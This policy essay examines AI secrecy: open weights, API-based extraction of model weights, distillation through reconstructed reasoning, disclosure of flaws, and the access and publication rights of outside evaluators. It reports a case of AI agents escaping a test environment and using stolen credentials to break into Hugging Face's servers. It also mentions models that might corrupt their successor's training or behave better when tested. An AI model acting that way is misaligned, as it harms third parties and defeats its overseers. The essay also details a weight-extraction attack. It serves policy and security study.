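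**How far behind are open models?** Rescorla estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese models, which were also the best open-weight models, had historically trailed the leaders by about six months to a year. He used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. By some measurements, two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were competitive with closed models on certain tasks.

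The gap between open and closed models is different from America's lead over China, though people often confuse the two. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who in June put that lead at six to nine months. The figures are similar, but a Chinese company can keep its best model private just as an American one can. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had done so. If they have, the American lead is smaller than the gap between open and closed models suggests.

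The best argument for open weights is that anyone can check them without permission. A company can revoke outside researchers' access to its model when it dislikes their results, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Users of open weights also do not have to accept the developer's decisions about which questions the model will answer. In 2026 a Chinese model helped stop a rogue OpenAI agent, which Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, presented as an example of how the guardrails on American models hinder defenders.

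There is also a strategic argument for publishing weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers as the global default for open-weight AI. If American companies publish no competitive open-weight models, researchers and businesses worldwide will build on models whose training they have less reason to trust. The House committee seems to agree, since it recommends building an American alternative, but it also wants to punish those who extract capabilities from American models.

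The case for withholding model weights is that publishing them is irreversible, and nobody can predict everything a model will enable. A company that withholds the weights can still publish them a year later if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't take them back if it discovers a large danger after release. The people harmed would also probably not be those who benefited from the release.

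Even a company that keeps its weights closed may not think openness is the main problem. In its July 2026 position on open weights, Anthropic said it was concerned about authoritarian militaries and security services using AI, and that whether a model was open was "irrelevant" to this concern. It said the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. A secondary concern was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

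Much of this disagreement is about the value of a delay of six months to a year. If open models keep catching up, withholding a closed model's weights only delays attackers from getting similar abilities. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that the new model can find, but much less valuable for an ability that open models already have. The case for secrecy is therefore good for a model with dangerous new abilities and gets weaker as the model ages, so a company could reasonably publish old weights while guarding new ones. That would also give researchers fixed versions to study, though not the models whose risks matter most.

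### How much a model's answers give away

Even if no one steals a company's model weights, the model's outputs can reveal something about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of several commercial models by sending ordinary requests to their public interfaces.

The method exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. For a prompt *p*, the model first computes a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*p*). It then multiplies them by a large table of weights, *W*, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary:

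scores = *W* × *g*(*p*).

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while *h* in Meta's LLaMA models was between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of only *h* basic patterns. If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each answer would be a list of five scores. Once an attacker had two lists that were not multiples of each other, every later list would be a combination of those two.

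An attacker can thus find *h* by sending many random prompts and counting how many of the resulting lists of scores are not weighted sums of earlier ones. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose *h* is publicly known to be 2,048, the count stopped rising at exactly that number. The attacker can also use the same lists to recover *W*, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

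Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores, so the researchers had to recover them indirectly. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. An attacker could give an unlikely token a bonus large enough to place it among the most likely, then subtract the bonus to find its original score. Repeating this for every token gave the full list of scores.

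Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover all of *W* for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They spent under $200 to find *h* for the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering all of its *W* would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing and deleted the OpenAI data. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

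The thieves in this scenario would get only one layer, which is far from enough to run the model. The features that made the attack possible also have legitimate uses. Researchers use token probabilities to measure how confident a model is and whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and they use score bonuses to control what it writes. Restricting these features protects a small part of a company's weights but makes its model harder to study. Hiding only the probabilities may not stop the attack, since Carlini and colleagues developed a version for interfaces that allow bonuses but show no probabilities.

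### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Copying a model's abilities is often more useful than copying a layer of its weights. A developer can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can distill them too.

The most useful outputs for this purpose include the reasoning that many models write before they answer. With the reasoning for a maths problem, the student model can imitate each step rather than only the final answer. Companies therefore often hide this text or show users only a summary. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning. Another reason was safety, because OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. This is easier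 if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable to customers.

Both reasons are plausible, but they support different rules. Preventing copying requires hiding the reasoning from anyone who might train a model on it. Monitoring only requires that the company not shape the reasoning during training, so an outside evaluator could read it without making it less useful for monitoring.

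Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

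These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest here, and Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune that the industry has long argued over what separates standard practice from fraud. But others have since made similar accusations. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction, and added that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

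Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This makes sense, since whoever copies a model can choose which answers to train on and leave out the refusals. But the danger is much less well documented than the commercial loss. Anthropic offered no measurement of how unsafe the copies are, and a developer that distils a model can add its own safeguards.

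It is also uncertain how much hiding the reasoning helps. If copiers can get a model to write a convincing substitute, hiding the original only slows them down. Hidden text can also leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's process for compacting long conversations that let researchers at the security company Xint move reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

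Keeping a model's full reasoning secret also limits what users and safety researchers can check. A user who sees only a summary cannot find the step where a calculation went wrong, or see that the model considered and dismissed a serious objection. Safety researchers cannot look for signs of deception in the text where they would most expect to find them. Full reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model may not write down everything that influenced its answer, but a summary can introduce further errors.

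Efforts to catch copiers can affect researchers even more directly. Anthropic looks for a huge volume of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. A thorough safety test looks much the same, because an evaluator may send thousands of small variations on one question to measure how often a model fails. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research, because fraudsters had often used those programmes to get access. That was a reasonable response, but it burdened some of the people most likely to check the model's behaviour. A company could reduce that burden by verifying researchers once and exempting them from the limits meant for copiers.

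### Total research transparency

Companies could also show much more to one another. *Plan A*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China regulate advanced AI together under "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that one researcher can run.

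This plan would keep secret both customers' data and the weights, the latter even from the researchers who work on the models. It thus separates the finished model from the knowledge of how the company made it, though companies tend to guard the two together.

Cotra works at METR and had just helped run a study of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR had to decide in advance what to ask and show how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form other than readable English, and all four participating companies said theirs did not. But it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though a description might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Under total transparency, outsiders could examine a company's work before deciding what mattered.

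Less secrecy would also make rules easier to enforce. If governments banned a dangerous training method, rival researchers could see whether anyone was using it, and they would have the expertise to recognise it and a reason to complain. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into a model that a government or army relied on.

The security objection to transparency is that keeping research secret protects a lead almost as well as keeping weights secret. RAND lists computing power, data and improvements to algorithms among the things needed to reproduce a model's weights. Transparency would reveal the improvements, so a country with enough chips could train an equally capable model without stealing anything. Cotra accepts that the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property.

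The plan would let anyone run any experiment, including ones that retrain a model. A person could then remove a model's safeguards without holding its weights, unless somebody checked what people did with the results. That check would restore some of the gatekeeping the plan is meant to remove.

A lead matters less while both countries keep to an agreement not to race. If the agreement broke down, each side could stop sharing new work, but it would keep what it had already learned from the other. Both countries would therefore need a good deal of confidence in the agreement before starting total research transparency, although one of the main purposes of transparency is to create that confidence. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects governments to end up with something more limited, based on outside auditors.

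## When should weaknesses found in testing be published?

An outside auditor who finds a dangerous weakness in an AI model has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the weakness warns users and puts pressure on the developer, but also informs people who want to exploit it. Computer security specialists have argued over this choice for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from their answers.

### Who gains more from publication

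Cryptographers often say "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire argues that either can be right, depending on how much publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: program code that many people can inspect and repair |
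| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning that many defenders need but attackers could also use |

Swire also explains why computers differ from minefields. Secrecy works best against an attacker's first attempt, because the attacker then learns about the defense. Hackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program again and again, learning something each time. A chatbot is similar, since anyone with an account can try thousands of requests and see which ones it refuses. Secrets about its safeguards probably won't last long unless the company notices the probing and stops it.

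Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the lessons of software to AI too quickly. Software flaws are an unusually easy case because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Hackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. When a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building.

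AI misuse may be even harder to defend against, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one example from Shevlane and Dafoe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and no patch can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research with a potential for misuse will do more harm than good to security. They leave aside the other benefits of open science, and they consider research in general, including new models. A faulty chatbot filter is much more like a software flaw, because its developer can change it.

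### How coordinated disclosure works

The usual compromise in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed delay. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and privately sends the maker a report, with a suggested fix where possible.
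2. If the maker doesn't reply, the finder brings in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will aim to do this after 15 days instead of 30.
3. The maker releases a fix. The finder gives users time to install it before sharing the full technical details, which Anthropic will do after 30 days instead of 45.
4. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway. Anthropic is cutting this deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

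The new deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic allows seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and will agree on a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

The reason for the change is that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it may not stay secret for 90 days. Anthropic reports a rising rate of such rediscovery but gives no figures. The company has also had difficulty keeping to its own deadlines. Some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, and it gave the people responsible for that software another 30 days.

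Shorter deadlines make more work for the people who maintain software, many of them volunteers. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, which lets maintainers decide who learns of them first. That makes sense for the first few weeks, but a maintainer who could postpone publication forever would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

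### A worked example

Suppose the daily harm from a flaw equals the number of attackers who know about it times the share of systems still exposed.

| What happens | Attackers who know | Systems exposed | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| The finder publishes, and most users have the fix | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The finder publishes, but half the copies cannot be fixed | 100 | 50% | 50 |
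| The finder publishes before there is a fix | 100 | 90% | 90 |

Publication is better than secrecy in the second row and much worse in the third. The two break even when the exposed share is 9%, since 100 × 9% = 9.

The last row shows why finders usually warn the maker first. If they publish 30 days before the fix, they add 81 units of harm a day compared with secrecy, or 2,430 in total. Once everyone has the fix, publication reduces harm by only 4 units a day, so it would take more than 600 days to offset the harm added earlier.

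By this formula, however, the best option is for the maker to fix the flaw and everyone to keep quiet, which gives 10 × 5% = 0.5. This is occasionally right. But users may put off an update if they don't know how much it matters, attackers can often learn about the flaw from the fix, and makers of similar products never find out that they have the same problem.

The formula also keeps the number of attackers at 10 for as long as the flaw stays secret. If others keep rediscovering the flaw, secrecy gets worse over time. Even when half the copies cannot be fixed, secrecy loses its advantage once 56 attackers know about the flaw, because 56 × 90% is slightly more than 50.

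Swire's article discusses two other effects that the formula omits. One is deterrence, since attackers who learn that a system is well defended may leave it alone. The other is accountability. A company that expects its flaws to stay secret can save money on testing, and customers will find it hard to distinguish it from a more careful rival. Publication gives customers some basis for choosing between them and gives both companies a reason to improve their next product. So even if secrecy reduces attacks on today's product, it may reduce trustworthiness and, eventually, safety.

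### The evidence from software

Data on attackers' behaviour are scarce because companies often fail to notice or report attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) instead used honeypots, decoy computers that have no legitimate visitors. They searched traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003 for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws, and found attempts on 44 of them.

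In a simple comparison over time, publishing a flaw without a fix added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw, which also made the flaw public, added an average of 0.25. Nearly all of that increase came from the change between the first two periods, so it may be due to chance.

A regression that adjusted for differences between flaws, periods and locations gave smaller effects. Publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and fixing a public flaw was followed by 0.17 more attacks. When the researchers also adjusted for the time since publication and since the fix, fixing a public flaw again reduced attacks. The study's results are fairly consistent in showing that publishing a flaw without a fix attracts attackers, but much less consistent on how a fix affects the number of attacks.

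Attackers do seem to learn from fixes. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a fix, compared with 40 days when there was none. The honeypots recorded attempted attacks, which usually fail against updated computers, but people who update slowly are in more danger after a fix comes out.

Publishing a flaw can also lead the software's maker to fix it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports a later analysis of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing working attack code before a fix existed did not make companies hurry. Both results may be right despite the apparent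 conflict, because announcing a flaw is different from handing out the means to exploit it. If so, a finder can put most of the pressure on the maker by setting a deadline and publishing a description of the flaw, without publishing the attack code.

These data all predate AI models that can find flaws or write fixes. Attackers and defenders both work faster now, and it is hard to tell which have gained more.

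### Why AI flaws are different

Developers retrain a language model to stop it from giving a harmful answer, because nobody can trace the answer to a faulty line of code and correct it. Retraining usually makes the answer rarer without ruling it out. If it reduces the rate to 2% of conversations, the chance of at least one such answer in 100 conversations is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Whether the weakness then counts as fixed depends on the harm the answer could do. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sensibly recommend that reports about a model's answers include how often the problem occurs.

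They also point out that flaws often transfer from one model to another. If a finder tells only one developer, the other affected models stay exposed, and publishing after that developer's fix could put their users at risk. But each additional company that learns of a flaw adds people who might leak it, and the finder may not know which companies to warn. Carlini and colleagues had an easier task when they warned companies about their attack on model weights, because they had tested only a handful of interfaces.

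Open-weight models fall under the third row of the table, because a developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to hide the flaw altogether. Anyone can test an open-weight model in private, so others are likely to find the flaw, and a business that has built a product on the model could add its own filter if it knew about it.

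Models that run only on a company's servers are in some ways easier to fix than ordinary software, because the company can change a filter for all its customers at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. If a flaw has a specific remedy and doesn't affect other models, there is little reason to delay publication for long.

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce draws a similar line. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could use and developers can feasibly fix, from behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and poor handling of users' mental health. When Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a public system, it tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, considering, for example, whether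 a fix is feasible and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

This distinction matters because the calculation above assumes an attacker. A chatbot that encourages a depressed user to stop taking medication can do harm even if no attacker knows about the flaw. Publishing the flaw lets users and their families take precautions, while keeping it secret mostly protects the company's reputation. Transluce makes an exception for details that would mainly help malicious people, especially where nobody can fix the model. It may also skip the advance warning to developers that retaliate against researchers or offer them no legal protection.

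### Where a tester can report a flaw

Testers who want to follow the rules may have trouble finding them. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms also varied in length, with 53 fields in one and seven in another.

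Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems. A developer gains nothing commercially by helping a rival, so the tester has to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI is "decades behind" software in this respect. Their system turns one report into a standard file and sends it to the developers, databases and coordinators the tester selects. It keeps no central copy, which avoids creating a store of unfixed flaws that would attract attackers.

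Longpre and Appel had earlier proposed a central body to receive reports and pass them on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a body could use subscriptions, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive every report tagged with one of its models. A central body would spare testers a lot of work, but it would have to keep the reports secure and decide when a company had delayed too long.

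According to Longpre and Appel, developers that pay people to report flaws in AI systems often pay only for security flaws, such as a way into the company's servers. Someone who shows that a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may get nothing. Longpre and Appel recommend extending the rewards to safety and trustworthiness flaws.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model can break the developer's terms of service, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) warned in a policy brief that leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, and that researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test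 in good faith and follow published rules.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any organisation can adopt. HackerOne explains that an organisation adopting it authorises the research and promises not to take legal action. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The US Justice Department has a policy on good-faith security research, but CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had pressed the department to clarify how the policy applied to AI.

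New laws may not help much. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on advanced AI. These bills regulate developers, but they can still affect researchers indirectly. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The simplest way for a developer to reduce that risk is to make its model refuse anything that looks like hacking, including a defender's request for help checking their own network.

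A safe harbour also creates a security risk, because attackers can pretend to be researchers. But the version that Longpre and Appel propose protects testers only if there is no evidence that they broke the company's rules for research. Those rules can forbid testers from keeping other people's data or publishing before a deadline.

### Rewards that come with silence

A company can invite outside testers and still prevent them from publishing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which took applications from April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated the model's safeguards on five biology questions. OpenAI later doubled the reward and extended the programme to GPT-5.6. Testers had to be invited or approved, and a confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

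OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the winning prompt secret, but a much weaker one to keep every finding secret. If a tester disclosed only that they had defeated the safeguards, and whether the company had fixed the problem, attackers would gain very little and the public could learn whether to rely on the safeguards. Under these terms, testers need OpenAI's permission to disclose even that, so the public depends on the company to report its own failures.

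Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competitive advantage as separate motives for secrecy, and a blanket confidentiality agreement serves both. A better agreement could let the company keep prompts and harmful answers secret indefinitely but allow testers to publish the overall result after 60 or 90 days. Confidentiality agreements can also bind professional evaluators. Transluce, for example, acknowledges that agreements it signs to get special access may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy.

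### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Biologists have tried a compromise of this kind. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for genes that encode dangerous proteins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. In 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and checked whether the software would still recognise them. Thousands of the variants went undetected.

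The team, which included people from several organisations, developed better screening algorithms and put them into use before publishing, much as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The new algorithms greatly increased detection, although a small share of the variants still got through. They also protect people only where DNA companies screen their orders and have installed the new version, so some exposure was unavoidable.

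The researchers published the finding and the general approach so that other DNA companies would know they needed to update. They put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, where what people can see depends on their need and on checks, because publishing everything would have given attackers a collection of designs that had already passed the old screening. In Swire's terms, they treated the finding as information to share and the designs more like a military secret.

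The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, decides on requests for the material. Applicants explain who they are and why they want it, and those approved must accept conditions on its use. This is better than leaving the decision to Microsoft, where the project began, because a company has more reason to turn away its critics. This arrangement still gives one organisation considerable power over who can check an important result.

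Restricting access mainly makes replication harder. Any scientist can read the paper, but only approved ones can rerun the test on the same variants to check the detection rates. Scientists whose replication fails may not be able to publish the data that would show why, so readers have to trust them too. Applying for access also takes time, and a young researcher without a well-known institution may find it harder to show a legitimate need.

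How much security tiered access provides depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Tiered access is meant to keep results from these people. It does little against a state laboratory that could produce its own designs, and it becomes less useful as better AI tools let more people do the same work. The restrictions should therefore loosen as the danger from the old data falls, and IBBIS's arrangement allows for releasing material later.

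## How much may outside evaluators see and publish?

IBBIS controls access to one fixed set of protein designs. An outside evaluator of an AI company needs access to much more, including unreleased models, internal records and staff, and usually has to ask the company for it. The company decides what the evaluator may see and publish, and it can easily allow broad access but restrict publication, or the reverse.

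### What each level of access shows

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users | Nothing that customers could not discover themselves |
| Model without safeguards, with its full reasoning | What the model can do when it does not refuse, and what it writes while working | Dangerous answers, and text that rivals could use for distillation |
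| Internals and checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) | When a behaviour appeared, and which internal calculations go with it | Training methods, the model's design and possibly its weights |
| Company records | Whether monitoring covers everything it should, and whether public claims match private data | Unfixed weaknesses, plans and spending |
| Conversations with staff | What the records leave out, and where to look next | Anything the staff know |

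In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the finished model and its full reasoning. Testing only the finished model can underestimate its abilities, because it may refuse to do things it is able to do. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its report, as METR (2026) noted at the top. This left METR less free to publish than a journalist with an ordinary subscription, even though it saw far more than the public could.

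Even a thorough test of a finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

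Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Records and interviews also let an evaluator check what a company claims about itself. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review of it, sent written questions, and interviewed key employees. Testing Anthropic's models would not have shown whether its own staff found the report convincing.

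Wider access lets a few more people see a company's secrets. If 1,000 employees can already see some material, and evaluators leak as often as employees do, adding six evaluators raises the expected number of leaks by 0.6%. But attackers can also target the evaluator's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

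An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can avoid some of this risk by using the company's computers. Embedding can therefore let evaluators see more while less material leaves the company, although they could still disclose what they remember.

### The promises and the negotiations

By September 2026 there were already complaints about how much outsiders could investigate. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had examined the Hugging Face incident. A letter that month from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit.

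The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and his company said they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reports, however, that both companies sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take those secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

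These precautions have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely if a colleague is watching. The second rule would also be harder on a nonprofit like METR, which works with both companies, than on a large consultancy with plenty of people to send.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but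 that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for exactly what each company demanded, but the replies confirm part of the story. A company that must sign off a report can block it. Inexperience could justify giving the company time to correct factual mistakes, but not giving it the final word. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its approval of METR's text in June, unless OpenAI had changed its policy since then.

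Companies can also influence evaluators by choosing and paying them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody edits its report.

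### Anthropic's terms and METR's first findings

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

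METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It had spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

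METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Using a benchmark index, it got a factor of 1.9, but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

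Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That is hard to reconcile with "narrow" redactions, though the assessment began before the October announcement and may have had different terms. The terms of a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the estimate if they trust METR's judgement, but they have little evidence with which to check it.

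Still, METR's access produced information that outsiders could not have found themselves. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version with a central estimate just below two and the admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

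Calling 1.97 "less than two" is accurate but misleading, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had the right to redact this comparison but did not. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with full editorial control would probably have softened these public disagreements.

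### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense while OpenAI fixes a weakness, as in coordinated disclosure, but much less sense when there is nothing to fix.

| Evaluator | Subject and access | Publication |
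|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices; employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic may require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one very large training run; METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
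| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks with selected models and records | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

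Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can appeal a redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

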